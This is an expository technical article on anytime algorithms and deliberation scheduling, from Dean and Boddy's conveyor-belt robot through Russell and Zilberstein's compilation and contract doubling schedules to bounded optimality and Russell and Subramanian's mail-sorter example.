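# Anytime algorithms and how they are composed in agents with limited computing time

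## Deciding under varying deadlines: Dean and Boddy's conveyor-belt robot

An anytime algorithm tends to return a better answer the longer it runs, over a wide range of running times. A user can usually also stop it without warning and still get an answer. Most algorithms do not work this way. A program that searches for a proof returns nothing until it finds one, and computer scientists have mostly judged programs by how long they take to finish. But a robot or a medical monitor often cannot wait for a program to finish, and the time available may not be known in advance. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, computer scientists at Brown University, named these algorithms in 1988. Later research covers both the algorithms themselves and the harder problem of how an agent with one processor and several problems to work on should divide its time.

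Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduce the problem through the example of a stationary robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and somebody behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. Classification takes a lot of computing, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to get the answer right. In the simplest version, it then pushes a button that sends the object into the proper bin, which takes practically no time. The belt may speed up or slow down with production, and objects may arrive singly or in clumps.

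Suppose the robot's classifier always takes four seconds. If an object allows only three seconds, the robot cannot classify it and falls back on a default reaction. If an object allows ten seconds, six go unused. If two objects arrive together and allow five seconds, the robot can classify one and must ignore the other, even if a rough look at both would have been worth more. Dean and Boddy grant that a fixed running time is fine when the time available hardly varies and events seldom coincide, or when a nearly optimal answer takes little time compared with the average wait. They thought such problems "somewhat rare", but did not measure how often they occur.

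Dean and Boddy argue that the robot instead needs an algorithm with three properties. The robot can suspend and resume the algorithm with negligible overhead, it can stop the algorithm at any time and get some answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way as the algorithm runs longer. Dean and Boddy regard the last two properties as the distinctive ones, and they point out that plenty of existing methods already qualify, including iterative approximation in numerical analysis and heuristic search that looks a variable number of moves ahead.

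### What a second of thought buys

An answer can improve in certainty, accuracy or specificity. The conveyor-belt robot's answer improves in certainty, since more analysis of an image makes a correct classification more likely. A route-finding program that keeps shortening a round trip improves in accuracy, because its answer gets closer to the best one. *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Lesser, 1993) describes a program that improves in specificity, the diagnostic component of the patient-monitoring system Guardian. The component starts with all possible faults and a default action, then runs tests that narrow the set of faults. A clinician who interrupts it gets the action attached to the narrowest diagnosis reached so far.

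Whatever the measure of quality, a scheduler needs an estimate of how fast it rises. An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its output as a function of running time, for a given distribution of inputs. The distribution matters because a profile measured on easy images will be inaccurate for a robot that faces hard ones.

Shlomo Zilberstein measured a profile for his travelling-salesman program, which looks for a short round trip through 50 cities. The program builds an initial tour and stores it as the current answer. It then picks two edges of the tour at random, switches them if that would shorten the trip, and repeats. Zilberstein ran the program many times on random inputs, stopped it at random moments and recorded the quality of the tour each time. The profile is the average quality at each running time, which climbs quickly and then flattens.

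Individual runs vary around the average. Zilberstein's table of results, which Garvey and Lesser reproduce, groups them by quality into bands 0.05 wide. After 0.2 units of time, the runs fall into five bands, and the fullest holds 48 percent of them. After 2.0 units, they fall into three bands, two of which together hold 92 percent. So extra time makes this program's results better and somewhat more predictable.

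All of this supposes that the algorithm is interruptible, as Dean and Boddy assumed. A user can stop an interruptible algorithm without warning and still get the quality shown in its profile. A contract algorithm also gives better results for more time, but the user must set its running time in advance, and it may give nothing if stopped sooner. Real-time A*, a search method from 1990, is roughly a contract algorithm. Before each move, it looks ahead to a fixed depth, which it sets from the time allowed. The conveyor-belt robot could use either kind if it always knew its deadlines and never had to revise them. But new objects keep appearing from behind the partition, and each one may force it to take back time it had planned to spend elsewhere.

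### Two parallel inventions

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, had much the same idea a year earlier. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) objects that computer scientists treat a computation as worthless unless it produces the final result, and asks for methods whose partial results have value. That value should rise with the amount of computation, and a small cut in time should reduce it only slightly. Horvitz later called this "flexible computation". In a footnote, Dean and Boddy call the work's conclusions "entirely compatible" with their own.

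Horvitz's main example has no fixed deadline. An automated system in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient who is gasping for breath has a certain condition. Further computing makes the estimate more precise, but any estimate loses value as the minutes pass, so the net value rises to a peak and then falls. The system should stop at the peak, even though further computing would make the estimate more precise. If the patient suddenly gets worse, estimates lose value faster, and the best choice may be a different method that improves faster at first and more slowly later.

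This is a case of metareasoning, reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out the stopping time for a simple profile in which the result after t seconds has value 1 − e^(−kt) and each second of delay subtracts c. The agent should stop when another moment of computing would add as much value as the delay loses, at t = −ln(c/k)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. Doubling c reduces the best stopping time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to only 0.02. Both net values also account for the hundredth of a second the agent spends working out when to stop.

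Engineers of real-time systems, whose programs must meet deadlines for safety, had a similar technique called imprecise computation. Jen-Yao Chung, Jane Liu and Kwei-Jay Lin issued a report on it at the University of Illinois in 1987, which Dean and Boddy cite. The technique lets a system use a rougher but still usable answer when time runs out before the exact one is ready, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (1991) explain in *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations*. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* divides each task into a mandatory part, which the system must always complete, and an optional part that follows, which it can cut short. Such a task is therefore interruptible only after its mandatory part is finished, which suits an aircraft controller better than a guarantee of just any answer would.

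### Scheduling backwards from the last deadline

The intensive-care system has one question to answer, but the robot may have several objects on the belt at once, each with its own deadline. It has only one processor for deliberation, so time spent on one object is lost to the others. Deliberation scheduling means deciding how much computing time to give each of several decisions. In the 1988 paper, each object also has a profile, which gives the utility of the robot's best guess after a given amount of computing time. The goal is to maximize the sum of the utilities, and computing done on an object after its deadline adds nothing.

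How hard this is depends on the shape of the profiles, and Dean and Boddy distinguish five classes. In the broadest, utility merely never falls as thinking time grows. The other four are special cases:

- One-shot improvement: nothing until a certain time, then the full value at once. This is the classifier that always takes four seconds.
- Linear improvement without limit.
- Linear improvement up to a ceiling.
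- Diminishing returns: utility rises continuously, and its slope never increases.

The choice is easy when improvement is linear and unlimited. At every moment the robot should think about whichever live object has the steepest line, and it doesn't need to look ahead because the improvement never levels off. Diminishing returns are more realistic and require a more careful algorithm, which is described next.

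1. List the objects by deadline, latest first, and set the time allotted to each at zero.
2. Take the stretch of time between the latest deadline and the one before it. Only the last object is still open then.
3. Cut the stretch into short slices of equal length. Give each slice to the open object whose profile is steepest at its present allotment, and add the slice to that allotment.
4. Move back to the stretch before, in which one more object is open, and do the same. Continue back to the present moment.

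In a later version, which Garvey and Lesser summarise, the scheduler then goes back and gives each object a single block of time. The blocks are in order of deadline, so nothing that was on time before becomes late.

A small example shows why the direction matters. Object A is due in 2 seconds, and successive seconds of computing on it yield gains of 6, 3 and 1. Object B is due in 4 seconds, with gains of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Working backwards, the robot first assigns seconds 4 and 3 to B, for gains of 5 and 4, because A will have left the belt by then. In seconds 2 and 1, both objects are still on the belt. A gets both seconds, for gains of 6 and 3, because a third second on B would add only 2. Each object therefore gets 2 seconds. The alternative is to start from the present and always take the largest immediate gain.

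| Second | Schedule from working backwards | Largest immediate gain first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, gain 6 | A, gain 6 |
| 2 | A, gain 3 | B, gain 5 |
| 3 | B, gain 5 | B, gain 4 |
| 4 | B, gain 4 | B, gain 2 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

The shortsighted schedule goes wrong in the second second, which it gives to B because thinking about B then gains 5 points and thinking about A gains only 3. B could have gained those 5 points later, when more thinking about A would be useless. Working backwards avoids the mistake because it assigns those later seconds before the ones that could help with either object.

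If returns diminish, meaning slopes never increase, the next slice of time spent thinking about an object is always worth at least as much as any later slice. The scheduler can therefore compare objects on their next slices alone, without missing a large gain that follows a small one. Dean and Boddy state that for any margin of error, some slice length brings the schedule within that margin of the best possible. The robot follows the schedule until it predicts a new event, then draws up a new one.

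### What the schedule takes for granted

The result rests on eight assumptions, and Dean and Boddy say "without further argument" that one can relax the first four in realistic problems. One of these four is that switching the processor from one object to another has no overhead. They are more worried about the assumption of independence, because summing the utilities makes sense only if the best response to one object does not depend on the response to another. This is plausible for a robot that sorts objects into bins, but much less so for one that must assemble them.

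Another assumption is that the robot's reaction time is negligible. If the robot has to reach out and grasp an object, it must finish thinking early enough to leave time for the reach, and the time needed may change as the robot revises its plan. Some cases are still easy. For example, if the goal is only to minimise thinking time plus acting time, the robot should stop thinking once another second of thought would save less than a second of action. In general, though, Dean and Boddy concede that dropping this assumption can make the problem "arbitrarily complex".

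The robot also needs performance profiles. In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) tried gathering them for a simulated courier that makes deliveries on a grid, where each square has a 0.2 probability of containing an obstacle. A fully planned path averaged 1.07 times the direct distance, while a courier that found its way around obstacles without a planned path took about three times as long as the direct distance required. The time saved grew linearly with planning time until the path was complete, so the profile is linear up to a ceiling. The courier can plan later legs of its trip while it walks the earlier ones, and the scheduler again works backwards from the last leg. Scheduling became harder once the courier could also spend time improving the order of its stops, because the number of ways to interleave the two kinds of planning grows exponentially. Boddy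 and Dean settled for restricted patterns. Their success in gathering profiles is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since they designed the grid to make the statistics easy to collect.

In the doctoral thesis *Solving Time-Dependent Problems*, Boddy (1991) acknowledges that optimal scheduling with a reasonably complex model of the decisions is likely to require a lot of computation for many problems. In three worked examples, however, a restricted scheduler that needed little computation lost only a little expected utility.

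Perfect knowledge of the profiles helps less than one might hope. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must have delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes, which an anytime algorithm can improve, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing on each city would save. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4, by abandoning that plan and spending all six on the third city.

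Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether some division of a fixed amount of time reaches a given total is, in general, NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to pick, from items with costs and values, a set worth at least V for a total cost of at most C. Each item becomes a profile that stays at zero for as many steps as the item costs, then climbs one unit per step to the item's value and stays there. The time limit is C + V steps, and the target total is V. Reaching V takes V steps of climbing, which leaves at most C steps for the initial flat stretches. Any division of time that reaches the target therefore gives a set of items that solves the knapsack problem, and any such set gives a division that reaches the target.

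These profiles keep nearly all of Dean and Boddy's assumptions but drop diminishing returns. The tasks are independent, switching is free, the profiles are known exactly, and all the tasks even share a single deadline. But a profile that starts flat and then climbs is steepest in the middle, so a scheduler that considers only the next time slice computes a gain of zero and may never start the task. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the problem is again solvable in polynomial time if the profiles are concave, meaning that they have diminishing returns.

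The 1988 algorithm still works, but the result narrows where it applies, so its usefulness depends on how often real profiles are concave. Conitzer and Sandholm say that returns usually diminish, but seldom over the whole profile. Many algorithms have a set-up phase that yields nothing, and a route-improver stuck making one kind of exchange can start gaining again by switching to a more elaborate kind. However, Conitzer and Sandholm's proof establishes only a weak form of hardness, which leaves room for methods that run fast when the numbers involved are small. Dean and Boddy had already cited such a method for one-shot profiles.

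Later work on planners has had to handle non-concave profiles. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) describe two partial plans that each need about five more minutes of computing and both expire in six. Splitting the time evenly would finish neither, so the planner should spend it all on one. They show that the scheduling problem is NP-hard even with known deadlines, but tractable under a suitable condition of diminishing returns. For the other cases, they and their successors use greedy rules. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes one improvement, which is to judge each process by the block of time that would give it the best return per unit, instead of by its next slice. This lets a scheduler choose a process whose profile is flat at first. The resulting schedule is no longer guaranteed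 to be optimal, but that seems acceptable when the scheduler itself uses some of the available time.

Dean and Boddy hoped to build specialised decision procedures from a library of general-purpose anytime algorithms, using the results of several to make one decision. Their scheduler would then need a profile for the combination, but in 1988 they did not know how to derive one from the profiles of the individual algorithms.

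## Composing two algorithms: a repair system that diagnoses and then treats

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Shlomo Zilberstein, then a doctoral student there, worked out how to derive the missing profile. Their 1991 paper, *Composing Real-Time Systems*, covers how to divide the available time among the components when one anytime algorithm feeds another. It also covers how to keep the whole system interruptible, since a system built from interruptible parts is usually not interruptible itself. They returned to both problems at greater length in 1996.

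A simple case is an automated repair system with two components. Diagnosis identifies a fault from the symptoms, and therapy selects a treatment for that fault. Each gives better results with more time. The components depend on each other, because a carefully chosen treatment for the wrong fault does little good, so their utilities can't simply be added up like those of the conveyor-belt robot's separate decisions.

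### Splitting the seconds

Suppose the system has t seconds and gives x of them to diagnosis, leaving t − x for therapy. Let q1 and q2 be the performance profiles of diagnosis and therapy, and let U be the function that combines the two qualities into the quality of the repair. The best split is the x that maximises U(q1(x), q2(t − x)). Solving this in advance for every t gives a table of best splits and the best quality the system can reach in each total time, which is the performance profile of the whole system. Russell and Zilberstein call this compilation.

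Suppose diagnosis finds the fault with probability 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 after one, two, three and four seconds. Given the right fault, therapy finds a treatment that works with probability 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 after the same times. If a wrong diagnosis always leads to failure, the chance of a successful repair is the diagnosis probability multiplied by the therapy probability.

| Total seconds | Best split (diagnosis + therapy) | Chance of success |
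|---|---|---|
| 1 | none works | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 + 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 + 3 | 0.49 |

The two components' probabilities are multiplied, so the next second should go to the component whose probability it would raise by the larger percentage. Running either component for two seconds instead of one adds 0.20 to its probability. This is a 50% increase for therapy but only 40% for diagnosis, so with three seconds available, therapy gets two and diagnosis gets one.

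Both components have diminishing returns, but in the compiled profile the system as a whole gains nothing in its first second, 0.20 in its second, 0.10 in its third and 0.12 in its fourth. Composing algorithms with concave profiles can therefore produce a non-concave profile, which Dean and Boddy's scheduler cannot handle.

With smooth profiles, calculus gives the split directly. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, uses q1(x) = 1 − e^(−λ₁x) for diagnosis and q2(x) = 1 − e^(−λ₂x) for treatment, and takes the quality of the output to be their sum. At the best split, another moment spent on either component adds the same amount, so λ₁e^(−λ₁x) = λ₂e^(−λ₂(t−x)). Solving for x gives

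x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

If diagnosis improves twice as fast as treatment, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, then out of 4 seconds diagnosis gets 1.8 and treatment 2.2. Out of 10 seconds, diagnosis gets 3.8 and treatment 6.2. Diagnosis gets the smaller share in both cases because it reaches its plateau sooner. When t is below about 0.7 seconds, the formula would give treatment a negative time, so diagnosis should get all the available time. The sum keeps the algebra short, but it suits a real repair system badly because a treatment chosen with no diagnosis still adds to the total.

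### Why therapy needs more than one profile

The product is also a simplification, because it treats a diagnosis as either right or useless. A real diagnosis may narrow the fault to two candidates, which still helps therapy, though less than identifying the fault would. An ordinary performance profile cannot represent this, because it averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, while the quality of the inputs to therapy depends on how much time the compiler gives to diagnosis.

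Russell and Zilberstein's solution is the conditional performance profile, which gives the probability of each output quality for a given running time and input quality. Zilberstein uses a simpler version that gives only the expected output quality. One can draw it as a family of curves, one for each level of input quality, with higher curves for better inputs.

In the simpler version, the compiler passes only average quality from one component to the next, so it cannot distinguish cases that have the same average but different success rates. Suppose therapy succeeds 80 percent of the time after a perfect diagnosis, 10 percent after a half-complete one and never after a useless one. If the diagnosis is always half-complete, the system succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the diagnosis is perfect half the time and useless otherwise, its average quality is the same, but the system succeeds 40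 percent of the time.

### How hard compilation is

Dividing time between two components is easy because the compiler can try every split. Zilberstein describes a speech recogniser with three components. The first classifies the speaker by gender and accent, the second proposes several utterances that match the sound, and the third checks which makes linguistic sense. Larger systems may have dozens of components, and the number of ways to divide the time soon becomes unmanageable. There are more than 12 billion ways to divide 60 seconds among ten components, even if each gets a whole number of seconds and at least one.

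Zilberstein reports a proof that deciding whether some division of a given total time reaches a given output quality is NP-complete in the strong sense. This means that the problem stays NP-complete even when all the numbers involved are small. Unlike Conitzer and Sandholm's result for independent tasks, this one leaves no room for fast methods in that case. The proof starts from a version of the knapsack problem in which certain items can be packed only along with others. Zilberstein takes the result to imply that compiling a whole program at once may be practical only for small programs.

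For many programs, though, the compiler can work on one module at a time, which Zilberstein calls local compilation. Suppose the repair system gets a third component that carries out the treatment and succeeds with probability 0.50 after one second and 0.80 after two, with no improvement after that. The compiler treats diagnosis and therapy as a single module whose profile is the table above, so it only has to divide the total time between that module and the new component. With five seconds, giving the pair four and the new component one yields 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.21, while giving them three and two yields 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The pair therefore gets three seconds, which the table already splits into one for diagnosis and two for therapy. For a chain of ten components and 60 seconds, local compilation takes about 16,000 comparisons instead of 12 billion.

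The number of steps grows linearly with program size if each module has a bounded number of inputs. The result is optimal, at least when the profiles are deterministic, if better input always gives better output. If it doesn't, the compiler might discard a mediocre intermediate result that would have led to a better final one. Both conditions seem mild, and Zilberstein considers them desirable design principles anyway.

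Zilberstein also requires the program to form a tree, so that no result feeds two modules. This rules out programs such as E(D(B(A(x)), C(A(x)))), the example in the 1994 paper. One could read A as processing sensor readings, B and C as separate diagnoses of electrical and mechanical faults, D as reconciling the diagnoses, and E as therapy. The system needs to run A only once. Suppose, however, that local compilation finds that the best four-second version of B(A(x)) gives two seconds to A and two to B, while the best four-second version of C(A(x)) gives one second to A and three to C. When the compiler combined them, it would count three seconds for A and assume two different qualities for A's single result.

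One solution is to fix the time for A, compile the rest as a tree, and repeat this for every possible allotment to A. With 60 possible allotments, this multiplies the work by 60 for one shared component and by 3,600 for two, so it is practical only when few components are shared. Zilberstein developed approximate methods that run efficiently on programs with shared components but do not guarantee the best schedule.

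Zilberstein and Russell (1993), in *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action*, applied compilation to a robot navigation system. They kept the conditional profiles in a library, compiled the division of time in advance, and added a monitor that worked while the robot ran. They also extended gradual improvement from planning to sensing and carrying out the plan. The monitor matters because a robot that finds its map better than expected, or meets an unexpected obstacle, can gain by revising the remaining time allotments. A schedule fixed in advance could be optimal if every component performed exactly as its profile predicts and the world changed only in foreseen ways.

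One practical advantage is that programmers can write the components without knowing the deadlines. In conventional real-time design, each component has to meet a time limit that may not be settled until late in the project, and engineers then tune the parts by hand to try to make the whole system fit the time available.

### Getting interruptibility back

The compiled repair system reaches 0.42 in four seconds, but only if the four-second limit is set at the start. It spends the first two seconds on diagnosis, so a user who interrupts after two seconds gets no treatment, although the profile gives 0.20 for that time. A user who interrupts after three seconds gets the result of two seconds of diagnosis and one of therapy, which is 0.28 instead of 0.30. The best three-second run spends one second on diagnosis and the best four-second run spends two, so a system that finishes a three-second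 run and then gets another second cannot improve the diagnosis without restarting therapy. The compiled system is therefore a contract algorithm, even if both of its parts are interruptible.

Russell and Zilberstein make the system interruptible again by running it repeatedly, with contracts of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest finished result. Each run uses the compiled split for its own length. An interruption wastes the most time when it comes just before a run finishes, because that run has not yet produced a result.

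| Length of run | Finishes at | Longest run finished just before then | Ratio of time to that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

Under the doubling schedule, the ratio of the time elapsed to the length of the longest completed contract run approaches 4 but never reaches it. A schedule's acceleration ratio is the largest possible value of this ratio at an interruption, excluding the period before any run has finished. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) explains that the acceleration ratio can be read as the increase in processor speed needed to make up for not knowing the deadline. On a processor four times as fast, the doubling schedule does at least as well as a single run on the original processor planned with the deadline known in advance.

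Zilberstein calls this "a small, constant penalty". The penalty is constant in time, but the loss of quality depends on where the system is on its profile. Just before 15 seconds, the repair system has only the result of its four-second run, with a success rate of 0.42, although a single eight-second run would have reached 0.64. Just before 31 seconds, it has the 0.64 result. If neither component improves after its fourth second, the repeated runs do not reduce quality from then on.

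Doubling is the best rate. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches a²/(a − 1), which is 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 for either a = 1.5 or a = 3. Irregular schedules do no better on one processor. To prove this, let S_n be the time at which run n finishes, and suppose that the ratio never exceeds r. Just before S_n, the longest finished run is the previous one, whose length is S_(n−1) − S_(n−2), so S_n ≤ r(S_(n−1) − S_(n−2)). Writing g_n for the growth factor S_n/S_(n−1), this becomes g_n ≤ r(1 − 1/g_(n−1)). When r is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than g_(n−1) by at least some fixed amount. The growth factor would then keep falling until it dropped below 1, which is impossible because the total time cannot shrink. When r = 4, the growth factor can stay at 2, as it does in the doubling schedule.

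*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) extends the construction to several processors. Russell later reused the doubling schedule to build programs that can run without a deadline set in advance.

### When the system can guess the deadline

The factor of 4 assumes that nothing is known about when the interruption will come, but some information is often available in practice. Doctors may consult a diagnostic program shortly before a scheduled operation, for instance. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, had already shown how to sequence contracts when the designer knows the probability of each deadline. Angelopoulos and Kamali object that this approach's guarantee holds only on average, and only for the distribution the designer assumed. They wanted a schedule that exploits a good prediction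 and still keeps the ratio of 4 if the prediction is worthless.

The method stretches or shrinks the doubling schedule so that a run finishes exactly at the predicted time. Suppose the prediction is 30 seconds. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds would finish at 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds, so at 30 seconds the system would have only the eight-second result. If the runs instead last 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, they finish at 2, 6, 14 and 30 seconds, and the system has the sixteen-second result. A correct prediction lowers the ratio to about 2. The worst case stays at 4, because multiplying every run length by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them.

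No schedule that keeps the worst case at 4 can do better than 2, even when the prediction is correct, but a designer who trusts the prediction can accept a higher worst case. If each run is three times as long as the last, a correct prediction gives 1.5 and the worst case is 4.5. In general, Angelopoulos and Kamali show that with a worst case of r, the best possible value for a correct prediction is (r − √(r² − 4r))/2.

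The theoretically best schedule is too fragile to use in practice. If the interruption comes at 29.9 seconds instead of 30, the sixteen-second run is unfinished, the system has to use its eight-second result, and the ratio is nearly 4 again. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore schedule the run to finish a little early. A 10 percent buffer raises the ratio for a correct prediction from 2 to 2.22 and keeps it below 2.45 for any error of up to 10 percent in either direction. In their simulations with errors of that size, the 10 percent buffer averaged about 2.23, compared with 2.41 for a 5 percent buffer and 2.49 for a 20 percent one. To choose a buffer, the designer needs a fair idea of how wrong the prediction may be.

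Cruder information also helps. One correct answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question about the interruption lowers the guaranteed ratio to 2.83, and two correct answers lower it to 2.38. A single wrong answer can raise the ratio back to 4, but a more cautious scheme that asks ten questions guarantees a ratio of about 2.46 if at most one answer is wrong.

Later work replaces the single predicted interruption time with less precise predictions. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) considers a list of k possible times. It gives a schedule that keeps the worst-case ratio at 4 and guarantees a ratio of 2^(2−1/k) if one of the times is right. This guarantee is 2 for one time and 2.83 for two, and it approaches 4 as the list grows. Some pairs of times barely raise the ratio above 2. For example, a doubling schedule that finishes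 a run at 30 seconds finishes the next at about 60, so it suits both times. The worst pairs are those where the second time falls halfway between two such finishing times on a logarithmic scale, such as 30 and 42 seconds, because a schedule that suits one is badly timed for the other.

The same paper considers a prediction given as a probability distribution of the interruption time. The scheduler compares several doubling schedules, staggered evenly on a logarithmic scale, and picks the one with the longest expected finished run. Because the best schedule does at least as well as the average, the ratio of the expected interruption time to that expected length is at most 3.31 with two candidates and 3.03 with four. This bound approaches 4 ln 2, about 2.77, as the number of candidates grows. For some distributions, no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can achieve a ratio below 4 ln 2.

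This ratio is worse than the 2 that a single prediction offers, but the 2 holds only if the prediction is exactly right. For the hardest distributions, a small error in the predicted probabilities provably does only a little damage. When interruption times were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of its mean, choosing among four schedules gave a ratio of 2.51. A designer with a rough forecast probably does better to describe its uncertainty than to rely only on its most likely value.

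Infinitely many schedules have a worst case of 4, and the best one depends on which errors the designer most wants to avoid. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, compare each schedule with an ideal one that knows the interruption time but must respect the same worst case. The designer can minimise the largest or the average gap between the two, giving more weight to the errors that matter most. A designer who dislikes risk can instead optimise the expected result over only the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth. In their experiments, the resulting schedules beat both the exact-finish schedule and the one with a buffer.

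In *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, Angelopoulos and Simon (2025) study how much a designer who accepts a worst case above 4 can gain from a distribution. They work mainly with a closely related problem, in which a player makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, then pays the sum of the bids. A user who resubmits a job to a cloud service with ever longer time limits faces the same problem. Bids that grow by a fixed factor can be far from the best, even if the threshold has only two possible values. In one such case, as the permitted worst case grew, the player's total payment approached the threshold itself with the best sequence of bids and twice the threshold with fixed-factor sequences. Angelopoulos and Simon find the best sequence by solving a family of linear programs, one for each way the possible thresholds can fall between successive bids.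 This is slow when there are many possible values, so they also give an approximation that groups nearby values.

They also consider contract scheduling when the forecast changes during the run. The repair system might receive a new prediction after 14 seconds that its user will arrive at 50 seconds instead of 30. The scheduler keeps the finished runs and recomputes the rest to suit the new prediction as well as possible without exceeding the permitted worst case. The result covers only new predictions that move the interruption later and arrive just as a run finishes. If the user arrives earlier than predicted, the system may still be in the middle of its longest run.

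## Designing the best program for a machine: the mail sorter and bounded optimality

Compilation and the doubling schedule make good use of components that somebody has already chosen. They leave open whether a quite different program would do better on the same machine. Russell took up this question with Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist at Cornell. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), compare four standards for a rational agent:

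- Perfect rationality: at every instant, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began to deliberate.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of computations and action, allowing for the time the computations take.
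- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run in its environment.

Chess shows the problem with the first three kinds of rationality. A perfectly rational player would always have the best move ready in time, but finding that move takes far more computing than any real machine can do. A calculatively rational program would eventually find it, but perhaps 10^50 times too late, so it would lose on time. A metalevel rational program would examine only the lines of play that lead to the best choice it can reach within the time limit. But identifying those lines also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. The statistician I. J. Good described metalevel rationality in 1971 and offered a fairly simple procedure for approximating it in chess, but Russell and Subramanian judge the procedure to be far from optimal.

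### Why the choice is among programs

Each of these three standards asks for the best member of a set that includes things no program can deliver. Designers control only the program, and the program generates the computations and the actions. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

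l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

Such a program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 different programs, only a small fraction of which play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected score under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which one, and the definition doesn't help find it.

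Choosing among programs can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. If players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to betray every time. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman published a theorem about players that are simple machines. It shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of internal states the machines may have grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality with a limit on memory instead of speed.

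### Sorting letters under three kinds of time pressure

To find a bounded-optimal program and prove it optimal for its machine, Russell and Subramanian needed a much simpler machine than a chess computer. They chose an automated mail sorter, which scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it can't read the postcode well enough, it can send the letter to a reject bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has sent the current one to any bin. Each letter is a separate problem, so a program that does better on the average letter does better overall.

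The sorter's program is a sequence of decision rules, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a fixed running time and a fixed quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. A rule yields nothing until it finishes, so it is not an anytime algorithm by itself. The machine runs the rules one after another on the same image and, when time runs out, follows the best rule that has finished, which makes the sequence an anytime algorithm.

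Russell and Subramanian illustrate the method with three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure.

With a fixed deadline, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second rule, since running another rule first would only delay it. If each second has a fixed cost, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. At 0.05 per second, this is the seven-second rule, with a net value of 0.35.

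With a stochastic deadline, the designer knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment, and the machine gets a signal when the deadline arrives. A sequence of rules can then be worth more than any single rule. Its value is the sum of the improvements that successive rules bring, each multiplied by the probability that the rule finishes in time. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the two-second rule runs first, it finishes in time with probability 0.8 and adds 0.2. The five-second rule then finishes at 7 seconds, in time with probability 0.3, and adds 0.3. The sequence is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, and no other program does better.

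But the five-second rule alone also scores 0.25, because the sequence gains exactly as much from the early answer as it loses by delaying the better one. If the two-second rule had quality 0.3 instead of 0.2, the sequence would score 0.30, more than any rule run alone.

A designer with many rules can't try every sequence. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one optimal sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, because running a worse rule after a better one only wastes time. With 40 rules, this still leaves about a trillion sequences. Their method builds a table of the best value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time, extending shorter sequences to get longer ones. The computation is proportional to the square of the number of rules times their total running time. For some common deadline distributions, it doesn't depend on the total running time.

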